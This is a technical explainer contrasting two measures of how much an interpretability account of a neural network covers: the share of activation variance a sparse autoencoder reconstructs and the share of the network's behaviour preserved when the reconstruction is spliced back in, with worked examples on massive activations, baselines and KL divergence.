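# Activation Variance Explained and Behaviour Explained: Two Measures of How Much an Account of a Neural Network Covers

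## Two questions about an explanation of a network's activations

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of this work concerns the network's activations, the lists of numbers it produces at each stage of the calculation. Researchers look for an account of those numbers that a person can follow, and they need to measure how complete the account is. They can check how closely it lets them rebuild the activations, or they can run the network on the rebuilt activations and check how well it still works. Both checks produce a percentage, and people often quote one as though it were the other, but an account can score close to 100% on either check and close to zero on the other.

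### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most experiments on this subject use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each position, it then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation between input and output in terms of a "residual stream", a running vector at each position that equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, then does its calculation and adds the result back to the stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and the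 layers that alternate with them work on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens, and the model computes probabilities from those scores.

An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer for one input position. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. Explanations therefore usually describe directions in the space of activations, and a direction can combine all the numbers.

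Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that later layers will use it.

### Rebuilding an activation from an explanation

An explanation of an activation can take many forms, as long as some procedure can turn it back into an approximate activation. The most common form comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large network being explained. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works in two steps. An encoder computes a score for every direction in a large dictionary, keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction whose score was kept by that score and adds up the results, together with a fixed offset. Training adjusts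 the encoder and decoder so that the sum is as close as possible to the original activation.

Only a small fraction of the dictionary's entries are in use at any moment. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as "this text is in French", so that the list of active entries describes what the network is representing.

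Text can also serve as the explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs and another, shortened copy to turn the paragraphs back into an activation. The trained systems explain 60 to 80% of the variance. The researchers warn that the paragraphs can contain false statements about the text the model was reading, so a description can rebuild the activation fairly well and still get details wrong.

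In practice, the rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the remainder, the difference between the two, in its own right. Variance explained reflects the average size of this remainder, but size alone does not show whether the network needed what the remainder contained.

### Splicing and ablation

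To find out how well a rebuilt activation preserves the network's behaviour, researchers have to run the network. In splicing, they run it on some text up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the rebuilt one, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. They then compare the predictions with those of the untouched network. Gao and colleagues use KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved, and the rise in prediction loss, which measures how much worse the network has become at giving a high probability to the actual next token.

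Ablation removes one component and leaves the rest alone, by setting the component either to zero or to its average. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ablate a feature by setting its score to zero inside the autoencoder's reconstruction. They take the extra loss, over and above the loss with the full reconstruction, as the feature's importance. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%. (Perplexity is the prediction loss on a more readable scale: at a perplexity of 20, the network is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.)

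Splicing tests whether the explanation is enough to run the network on, while ablation tests whether the network depends on one particular piece. But a big effect from ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. When Delisle and Tan trained a second autoencoder on the same GPT-2 activations, 47 of the first one's 50 most important features had no match in it. They trace much of the damage from ablation to groups of features whose side effects cancel out until one of them is deleted. That damage reflects how the autoencoder happened to split up the activation more than anything GPT-2 represents.

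### What each question leaves out

With these tools, we can ask how much of the activation an explanation reconstructs and how much of the network's output it accounts for.

To measure how much of the activation an explanation rebuilds, one compares the original and rebuilt vectors at the same point in the network. Deleting all the later layers would not change this score. But the share of the output that the explanation accounts for depends entirely on those layers. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) gives the reason: "A model, however, is not its activations". The computation that later layers perform on them is what makes it a model.

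*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes what each score misses. Variance explained does not show whether the directions an explanation returns are the ones the model's behaviour depends on. A splicing score shows how much behaviour survives, but not which behaviour is lost with the part of the activations that the explanation leaves out.

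The question about output also requires someone to define "the output", which could be the full distribution over next tokens, the single most likely token, or the score on some task. The choice matters a lot. In GPT-2, Quemy could predict the model's own uncertainty about the next token from about six coordinates of an activation, but needed hundreds to keep the whole next-token distribution nearly intact. Both scores also depend on the inputs, since an explanation that does well on encyclopedia articles may do badly on computer code.

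### A network with two coordinates

The two questions can have very different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network's activation has just two numbers, *x* and *y*, which vary independently and both average zero over the inputs. The variance of *x*, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is 99, and the variance of *y* is 1. The network's output depends only on *y*. It is "plus" when *y* is above zero and "minus" when *y* is below zero, each half of the time.

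Suppose an explanation gives *x* exactly but leaves out *y*. The best replacement for *y* is its average, zero. The remainder is then *y* alone, with an average squared length of 1 out of a total of 100, so the explanation accounts for 99% of the variance. But with the rebuilt activation spliced in, *y* is zero on every input, so the network always gives the same answer. It agrees with the original on half of the inputs, the same as chance, so the explanation covers none of the behaviour.

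An explanation that includes *y* but omits *x* leaves a remainder with an average squared length of 99. It explains only 1% of the variance, but the network still answers every input correctly when run on *y* alone. Ablation also shows that the answers depend only on *y*, because deleting *x* changes none of them and deleting *y* removes the information the network needs to answer.

An explanation can even have a high score for variance and get every answer wrong. Suppose it returns *x* exactly but flips the sign of *y*. This reverses every answer, but the remainder is 2*y*, which has an average squared length of 4, so the explanation still accounts for 96% of the variance.

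The variance score also depends on the scale at which the network stores each quantity. Rescaling *x* would change the score but not the network's outputs, because the network doesn't use *x* to compute them. If the network stored *x* at ten times its present size, the explanation that covers only *x* would go from 99% to 99.99%. If it stored *x* at a hundredth of its present size, the same explanation would score about 1%.

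The behaviour score has a weakness here too, because an explanation that gave only the sign of *y* would get every answer right. The fact that it leaves out the size of *y* would show up only if someone tested it on another output that depended on that size.

Given room for a single direction, an autoencoder trained on this network's activations would learn *x*, because that removes 99 of the 100 units of squared error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that training on squared error allocates an autoencoder's limited capacity according to distance in activation space. Squared error does not directly measure whether any particular quantity remains predictable from the reconstruction.

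Real networks can come close to this. Quemy found that two of the 768 directions at GPT-2's final layer hold 90% of the variance but contribute almost nothing to the model's function. Removing the variation along those two directions did not worsen the model's predictions on a passage of test text. Keeping only the 32 directions of highest variance, which together hold about 99% of it, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two dimensions already hold 90% of the variance after GPT-2's third block of layers.

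GPT-2 is the extreme case, however. In Pythia-70m, a small open model that Quemy tested in the same way, the variance is spread over hundreds of directions, and choosing directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output. The size of the disagreement between the two answers therefore varies from model to model and must be measured for each one.

### Why people mix the two up

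Part of the reason is the amount of computation required. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run the language model over a body of text, stop at the layer they care about, and save the activations. They can then shuffle the saved activations, which helps training, and use them to train as many autoencoders as they like.

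Training on the model's outputs loses all of these savings. Each step needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, which Karvonen counts as four times the computation. The passes must go through every layer, which doubles the computation for a layer in the middle. Six autoencoders also need six separate runs. In his example, these factors multiply to as much as 48 times the computation for collecting activations, although the effect on total training time depends on the autoencoder's size relative to the model.

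Most autoencoders are trained to reduce squared error, so it is natural to report it as well. It is an easy proxy for a goal that is much harder to write down, which is to describe activations in terms of the quantities the network computes with. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment suggesting that the proxy can mislead. Gurnee found that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size did, though later work disputed whether random changes were the right comparison.

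The two scores often move together. A perfect reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, since the network is then running on its own activations. For imperfect reconstructions, Gao and colleagues found that squared error and the damage to predictions fell together along a smooth curve as they made their autoencoders larger with the number of active entries fixed. The pattern broke when they changed the number of active entries after training. They say that an autoencoder with some error left may fail to model the features most relevant to behaviour. Someone who only compares autoencoders of one family in different sizes could go a long time without noticing a difference between the two scores.

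The term "variance explained" can mislead because it comes from ordinary statistics, where the variance is usually in what the researcher wants to predict, such as income or blood pressure. Here the variance is in an intermediate quantity inside the network, but "90% explained" still sounds like a statement about the model. Engels and colleagues write in their abstract that autoencoders fall short of "completely explaining model performance", and in the same sentence they identify what is missing as unexplained variance in activations. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they test separately how the unexplained part affects the model's loss.

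*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, groups squared error and a splicing score together under fidelity, but adds that good scores on these are necessary but not sufficient. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) divides its metrics more clearly, with one group for reconstruction and separate groups for the model's behaviour and performance.

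Shi and colleagues collect published figures for what interpretability methods leave unexplained and find that they describe three different quantities. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure is a share of activation variance, and the autoencoders explained at least 65% of it. For an 18-layer model, it is a share of the traced influence from the input tokens to the output, and 39% of that influence passed through the remainder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it is a share of prompts, and the researchers judged that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of those they tried. Because these percentages have different denominators, comparing them can't show which model is better understood.

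## How the share of variance explained is computed, and how one direction can dominate it

Two papers can report the share of activation variance explained for the same autoencoder and give different numbers, because the formula leaves several choices open. In its usual form it compares two averages over a set of tokens:

share unexplained = average of ‖*a* − *â*‖² ÷ average of ‖*a* − *μ*‖²

Here *a* is the activation at one token, *â* is the activation rebuilt from the explanation, and *μ* is the average activation. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The top of the fraction is the average squared length of the remainder, and the bottom is the total variance. Variance explained is one minus this fraction. A perfect explanation scores 100%, and an explanation that returns the average activation for every token scores 0%. The score is negative when the errors are large enough,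 and it has no lower limit.

### Subtracting the mean

If someone forgets to subtract *μ*, the denominator becomes the average squared length of the activations. That equals the variance plus the squared length of *μ*, so the score goes up.

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, made this mistake in a small experiment on Pythia-70m and then published both sets of numbers. He sorted the activations into 4,096 clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster, so the only information kept about a token was its cluster label. This explained 88.9% of the variance at layer 3 and 80.4% at layer 4 when he did not subtract the mean, and 85.7% and 72.0% when he did. These figures imply that the average activation supplies about 22% of the average squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Under the mistaken formula, predicting the average activation for every token would get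 those scores without using any information about individual tokens.

Some software subtracts the average from the errors as well. The PerMetrics documentation page *EVS* defines an "explained variance score" that divides the variance of the errors by the variance of the true values, so an error that is the same on every token doesn't affect the score. The score matches the formula above only when the errors average zero.

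The two-coordinate network from earlier shows why this matters for behaviour. Its output depends on the sign of *y*, and its total variance is 100. Suppose an explanation reproduces both coordinates exactly, except that it always adds 10 to *y*. Its score is 100% if we centre the errors first, because they don't vary. The usual formula gives it 0%, because every error has a squared length of 100. If the rebuilt activation replaced the original, the network would answer "plus" on practically every input.

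### Pooling the errors or dividing token by token

The formula adds up the explanation's squared errors over all tokens, and the activations' squared distances from their average, before dividing the first total by the second. Dividing at each token and then averaging the ratios can give a very different result. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 1,000 and a squared error of 1, and another has a squared distance of 10 and a squared error of 5. The totals give 6 out of 1,010, or 0.6% unexplained. The ratios for the two tokens are 0.1% and 50%, which average to 25% unexplained.

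Heimersheim considers the pooled version the sensible one. He found that SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, both used the averaged version, and he couldn't think of a natural quantity it corresponds to. The averaged version gives extra weight to tokens whose activations are near the average, and it is undefined if a token's activation equals the average, since the denominator is then zero.

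He had first compared his own pooled scores with averaged scores from SAEBench, and another researcher, Josh Engels, pointed out the difference to him. In that comparison, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active features could match it. When he used one definition throughout, clustering explained 72 to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than the better ones. Among the autoencoders he plotted, scores under the two definitions were roughly proportional, but the ratio changed from layer to layer. The choice of definition therefore matters little for ranking autoencoders at a single layer, but a lot for comparing numbers from different papers.

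A less common version computes the unexplained share separately for each coordinate of the activation and averages the results. This score depends on the choice of axes, which is awkward because rotating the axes does not change what the network computes. In the two-coordinate network, an explanation that gives *x* and omits *y* leaves 0% of one coordinate unexplained and 100% of the other, for an average of 50%. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each new coordinate a variance of 50 and an error of 0.5, so the average drops to 1%. The pooled score is 1% unexplained with either set of axes.

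Pooling has a drawback too, since it can hide failures confined to a few places. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) argue that SAEBench's core scores, which include variance explained, can be as high as 0.99 while 5% of an autoencoder's features behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate. This is a hypothetical example that they did not measure.

### Rescaling activations to unit length

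Squared error also gives long activations far more weight than short ones. An activation 100 times as far from the average as another contributes 10,000 times as much to the variance. To prevent this, some researchers divide each activation by its length before training or scoring. Gao and colleagues did so for their GPT-2 autoencoders, and natural language autoencoders also work on unit-length activations.

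Once activations are rescaled to unit length, the score depends only on their directions. The network still runs on activations of the original length, so anyone putting a rebuilt activation back into it must store the original length separately and restore it. A high score on unit-length activations therefore covers slightly less than it seems to, because it doesn't measure whether the explanation accounts for length.

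### Three calculations called "variance explained"

So far, "variance explained" has meant the share of activation variance that a whole explanation reconstructs. People also use the term for the share of activation variance associated with the value of one feature, and for the share of a label's variance that a probe predicts. A probe is a simple predictor that estimates a label, such as the token's position in the text, from an activation.

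Shares of variance explained can differ greatly for the same network and all be correct. In the two-coordinate network, an explanation consisting of *x* covers 99% of the activation variance, and *y* accounts for the other 1%. Yet a probe that checks the sign of *y* explains 100% of the variance in the network's output.

For a single feature, the calculation measures how much the activations still vary, on average, once one knows the feature's value. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose a feature for French text shifts the activation by a vector of squared length 1,000, and the activations otherwise have a variance of 100. If one token in 1,000 is French, the feature accounts for about 1% of the variance. If half the tokens are French, it accounts for 71%, even though it shifts the activation by the same vector in both cases.

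The share of variance a variable explains depends partly on how much that variable varies in the data. A commenter on *x explains z of the variance in y*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of vitamin C, which may predict people's health less well than it used to because most people now get enough of it, even though the relationship between the vitamin and health has not changed. For the same reason, a small share of variance is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant. The shares of separate features can also add up to more than 100%, because features that tend to occur together explain some of the same variance, which is then counted more than once.

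### Massive activations

The choices about averaging, length and tokens matter more because activations in many language models differ in size. Delisle and Tan describe massive activations as unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. According to the earlier research they summarise, early layers write these values, which can be nearly the same whatever the input. The values serve to create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention from later positions regardless of their content.

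A small share of tokens with extreme activations can account for almost all of the variance. Suppose that one token in 100 lies 100 units away from the rest, always in the same direction, and that the remaining variance is 3. The outlying tokens contribute 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance, which is 97% of the total and lies entirely along one direction.

The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which data vary most. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models and found values from 70% to 99.9%. The share also changes a lot with depth. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% before the first layer and 93% after the fourth, then falls to 6% after the final normalisation step. Training produces this imbalance, since in copies of the same network with random weights, PC1's share is never much more than 5% at any layer.

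The share also depends on which tokens one includes. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, PC1's share fell from about 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, most of PC1's dominance disappeared only after they also left out the special markers that the model's software adds to the text. When they ran Llama without its usual start-of-text marker, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token. No single rule about which tokens to leave out seems to work for every model.

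The length of the test passages can also change the score. Delisle and Tan tested a published autoencoder for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token passages, 93.7% at 512 tokens and 88.1% at 2,049. Longer passages probably dilute the massive activations, since PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33% over the same range. The autoencoder rebuilt the rest of the activation about equally well, leaving 19% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained on the shortest passages and 18% on the longest.

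### Splitting the score in two

One can separate what the explanation does along PC1 from what it does everywhere else. Any remainder is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole remainder. The variance splits in the same way. If *w* is PC1's share of the variance, then

total share unexplained = *w* × (share unexplained along PC1) + (1 − *w*) × (share unexplained elsewhere)

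When *w* is close to 1, the second term hardly counts. Autoencoders also rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because mistakes there are so expensive in squared error. Delisle and Tan found that errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error in their autoencoders. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

share unexplained elsewhere ≈ total share unexplained ÷ (1 − *w*)

This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model they measured.

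Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme case. Out of every 100,000 units of variance in its middle layer, 99,888 lie along PC1 and 112 lie elsewhere. The autoencoder leaves 37 units unexplained, so its total score is 99.96%. But nearly all of those 37 units are among the 112 outside PC1. The autoencoder therefore fails to explain about 33% of the variance outside PC1, which is about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

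The following figures from Delisle and Tan show how the two scores compare across models:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 81.9% | 97.96% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78.3% |

The Qwen autoencoder has the highest total score of these, and the Gemma autoencoder has the lowest. Outside PC1, Qwen's score is the lowest, 11 percentage points below Gemma's. The total score mostly tracks how much of the variance lies along PC1.

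Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". This variance may not all carry content, and the network also needs PC1, since fixing it at its average can badly damage predictions in some models. But their probe results mostly support the name. They trained probes to predict several quantities from GPT-2's activations, including how common the current token is and how uncertain the model is about the next one. PC1 alone explained 0% of the variance in token frequency and 6% of the variance in uncertainty. With PC1 removed, the activation explained 94% and 60%, compared with 94% and 65% for the full activation. There are exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 alone explained 32% of the variance in how surprising the next token was, and removing it reduced what a probe could explain from 55% to 19%.

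It's not clear how many published scores this affects. Delisle and Tan trained their own autoencoders on passages of at most 128 tokens, where massive activations weigh heavily. They also tested autoencoders released by other groups. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection, the share unexplained outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total share unexplained, but in Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total. The ratio is low for OpenAI's autoencoders partly because they work on unit-length activations. When Delisle and Tan scored the same GPT-2 autoencoder on activations of the original length, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

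In Qwen Scope, a collection of autoencoders for the Qwen models, less than 1% of the tokens can greatly change an autoencoder's score. Its developers removed extremely long activations before training but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan scored an autoencoder from an early layer on all tokens and got about −2%, which is worse than returning the average every time. When they left out the longest 0.8% of activations, the same autoencoder explained 76% of the variance. For an autoencoder from a middle layer, leaving out those tokens lowered the score from 77% to 67%. So readers can't tell whether a score for Qwen Scope is too high or too low unless they know how the tester treated those tokens.

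### Why massive activations also distort rankings by ablation

Ranking features by ablation instead does not avoid these problems. Most of GPT-2's top-ranked features have no match in a second autoencoder, and the same is true of other models where PC1 dominates. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as matched if an autoencoder trained from a different random start had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2 and four other models, only 5 to 11% of the 50 most important features had a match, compared with 47 to 63% of all features.

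The cause is how the autoencoders rebuild PC1. These autoencoders keep the 64 highest-scoring features at each token and don't penalize large scores. A single feature pointing along PC1 could rebuild it, but so could two features that each point mostly in other directions, if their parts perpendicular to PC1 cancel out. Infinitely many such combinations rebuild PC1 with zero error, and each training run can end up with a different one.

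Deleting one member of such a pair can cause more error than deleting both. Suppose the massive activation has length *L* along PC1, and each feature makes an angle *θ* with PC1. To add up to *L*, each feature needs a score of *L* ÷ (2 cos *θ*), which is large when the features point mostly sideways. Deleting one feature removes half of the PC1 part and leaves the other feature's sideways part with nothing to cancel it. The squared error is then *L*² ÷ (4 cos² *θ*). With cos² *θ* = 0.03, which is in the range that Delisle and Tan observed, this is about 8.3 *L*², compared with only *L*² when both features are deleted. Ranking features by the error from deleting each one alone will therefore put both members near the top.

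Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 of these features in each model, about 1% of the features in use. To check that the damage came from the broken cancellation, they deleted the sideways part of each top feature's contribution and kept the PC1 part. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the rise in loss. They also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder with a penalty on large scores, so that building PC1 out of sideways features increases the training loss. With the penalty, a second run found 95% of the top 50 features again, up from 6%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

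The effect depends on how features are deleted. Setting a feature's score to zero on a massive activation produces a network state far from any that normally occurs. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero score with another nonzero score from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features reappeared in a second run, without retraining. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was still only 28%. The two Gemma models, where PC1 holds the smallest share of variance, already had stable rankings before this change.

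### Training with PC1 removed

As a correction, Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 before training the autoencoder. They compute its direction from the training activations and subtract that component from every activation. When they splice the rebuilt activation into the network, they add the original PC1 component back. In the models with unstable rankings, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–40% to 73–99.5%.

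Reconstruction also improved, but only slightly in most models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 fell from 33% to 22%, and the loss added by splicing fell by 44%. In the other models, the error outside PC1 fell by 1 to 5%. The corrected autoencoder uses one extra number per token, for PC1 itself. When four of the models were compared at equal budgets, three kept 68 to 80% of the gain and Qwen kept nearly all of it.

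For existing autoencoders, they suggest leaving the features that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes 1 to 4% of features and makes the rankings about as stable as retraining does. The autoencoder itself doesn't change, so its reconstruction error stays the same.

The correction copies PC1 from the original activation rather than explaining it, so a total score for the corrected system includes variance that no feature describes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, copying PC1 and replacing every other component with its average would score 99.9%. Anyone who uses this method should therefore report the score outside PC1.

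The correction also leaves most of the instability in place. Across all features, not just the top 50, only 44 to 68% recur in a second run, about the same as before the correction. Probes that used 20 of the corrected features to classify texts performed within one percentage point of probes on ordinary features. After the correction, written descriptions of the top features were better at predicting where those features would be active in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

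Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings pick out features that control what the model does. They chose five features from each top 50 and edited them to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, the edits never switched the verb in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected autoencoders, they switched it 7% of the time in GPT-2, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, where massive activations had not distorted the ranking, the edits worked about 64% of the time with or without the correction.

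## How the share of behaviour explained is computed, and how the baseline sets the score

Correcting for massive activations makes variance explained a fairer measure of the activations, but a test such as splicing is needed to show what the later layers do with them. Researchers can turn the result of that test into a score in several ways.

### A splicing test, step by step

The most common behaviour score is loss recovered. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes calculating it from three runs of the network over the same text. The first run leaves the network unchanged, the second replaces the activation at one layer with the rebuilt version, and the third replaces that activation with zeros.

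Researchers record the prediction loss each time. At a single position, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 nats if that probability was 50%, and 3.0 nats if it was 5%. Averaging over all positions gives one loss per run, and the score is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the splice) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

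*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an autoencoder that always returns zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. The score can also fall below 0% if the rebuilt activation harms the network's predictions more than zeros would, or rise above 100% if it happens to improve them.

### Zeros or the average as the baseline

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the splice is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) ÷ (13 − 2), or 91%. But a network that gave the same probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8, so the zeroed network does worse than uniform guessing. Zeroing removes even the part of the activation that is the same for every token, so the later layers receive input unlike any in training.

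Mean ablation, a milder baseline, replaces each activation with the average activation. If this gives a loss of 7, the same splice scores 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Against a baseline with a loss of 4, which a much smaller language model might achieve, it would score 50%, although the explanation and the increase in loss it causes are the same in all three cases.

The choice of baseline also affects comparisons with variance explained. An explanation that returns the average activation for every token scores 0% on variance explained. In this example, it recovers (13 − 7) ÷ (13 − 2), or 55%, of the loss when the baseline is zeros. With mean ablation as the baseline, it would score 0% on both measures.

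The score also depends on where in the network the splice is made. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the network has computed so far, whereas zeroing one layer's output removes only what that layer adds. Suppose zeroing a layer's output raises the loss from 2 to 2.5, and splicing in a rebuilt output raises it to 2.05. Loss recovered is 90%, about the same as in the first example, but the splice raises the loss by only a twentieth as much. Readers can see this difference if a paper gives all three losses, but not from the percentage alone.

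Gao and colleagues' autoencoder with 16 million entries recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, relative to a baseline that sets the residual stream to zero. They consider this baseline misleading because zeroing does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can get a high score.

### Stating the damage as lost training compute

As an alternative, Gao and colleagues estimate how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. They read this amount off a curve of loss against compute for models trained in the same way, then divide it by the compute used to train the original model. For GPT-4 with the 16-million-entry autoencoder spliced in, the result was 10%.

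The same autoencoder can score 98.2% when its loss is compared with the loss from zeroing the residual stream, and 10% when its loss is converted to training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that zeroing the residual stream raises GPT-4's loss by 10 nats. The 1.8% that the autoencoder fails to recover is then 0.18 nats. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. If it takes ten times the compute to lower the loss by 0.18 nats, then GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in has the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

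The compute figure is easier to interpret, but it isn't the share of behaviour explained. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still get most easy predictions right. Two models with the same loss can fail at different things, so the spliced GPT-4 need not resemble the smaller model in what it can do. The figure comes from a splice at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, with passages of 64 tokens. Computing it also requires a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but outside researchers rarely have for the models they study.

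### The KL score, and why it can disagree with loss

KL divergence takes in the probabilities of all tokens, not just the one that came next. If the original network gives token *t* the probability *P*(*t*) and the spliced network gives it *Q*(*t*), then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = sum over all tokens of *P*(*t*) × ln(*P*(*t*) ÷ *Q*(*t*))

This is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To turn it into a percentage, researchers average it over positions and compare it with the same average for an ablated network:

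KL score = 1 − (average KL with the splice ÷ average KL with zeros)

The points above about baselines also apply to the KL score, which depends on the order of *P* and *Q* as well. Suppose the original network gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the spliced network gives them 50% each. The divergence is 0.37 nats with the original distribution first and 0.51 nats with the spliced one first. With the original first, the largest penalties are for taking probability away from tokens that were likely in the original network, while with the spliced one first, they are for giving probability to tokens that were very unlikely in it. *C²R* (2026) puts the spliced distribution first, so its KL scores are not comparable with scores that use the other order. It also describes the score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula gives a negative number whenever the splice does more damage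 than replacing the activations with zeros.

Loss and KL divergence can give different results because predictions can change while the probability of the right token stays the same. Suppose the text is "She ordered a cup of tea", and the original network predicts the last word as "tea" with 50% probability, "coffee" with 40% and "soup" with 10%. With the splice, "tea" stays at 50%, but "coffee" drops to 10% and "soup" rises to 40%. The loss is 0.69 nats in both cases, so the splice seems harmless by that measure, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

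Changes in loss can also cancel out. If the splice makes the right token more likely at some positions and less likely at others, the average loss may hardly change. KL divergence is never negative, so every change in the predictions adds to the total.

Let *R*(*t*) be how often token *t* follows a given context in the text. The expected rise in loss in that context is the sum of *R*(*t*) × ln(*P*(*t*) ÷ *Q*(*t*)). KL divergence has the same formula with *P*(*t*) in place of *R*(*t*), so the two are equal if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. They can differ where the network is wrong about the text. For example, a splice that happens to correct one of the network's mistakes lowers the loss but raises the KL divergence, because it changes the network's predictions.

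KL divergence is therefore the better measure for a claim about what a particular network does, including its mistakes. Loss is better for checking that the spliced network still predicts text well. Neither is a very demanding test of whether training found meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values do only modestly worse on both.

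Autoencoders with the same squared error can also add different amounts of loss. Gao and colleagues compared types of GPT-2 autoencoder with 128 active entries each. At the same squared error, those that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring entries added less loss than the other types.

### Accuracy, logit difference and circuit faithfulness

Researchers who study one ability usually score the network on a task. A standard task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Accuracy is the share of these prompts on which the network ranks the right name first. The logit difference is the network's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the scores are converted into probabilities. A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", while a difference of 0.1 makes the two almost equally likely.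 If a splice reduced the difference from 3 to 0.1 on every prompt, accuracy would still be 100%.

Research on circuits often uses task scores. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that researchers believe carries out a task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the definition of faithfulness that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task. A circuit is faithful when |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small, where *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit and *F* is the score on the task. To measure *F*(*C*), researchers remove everything outside the circuit and run what is left.

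Since *F* is usually an average, this test can be too lenient. Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, and the circuit has 7 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 3, so it counts as perfectly faithful, but it gets half the answers wrong. Taking the absolute gap between the model and the circuit on each prompt before averaging avoids this.

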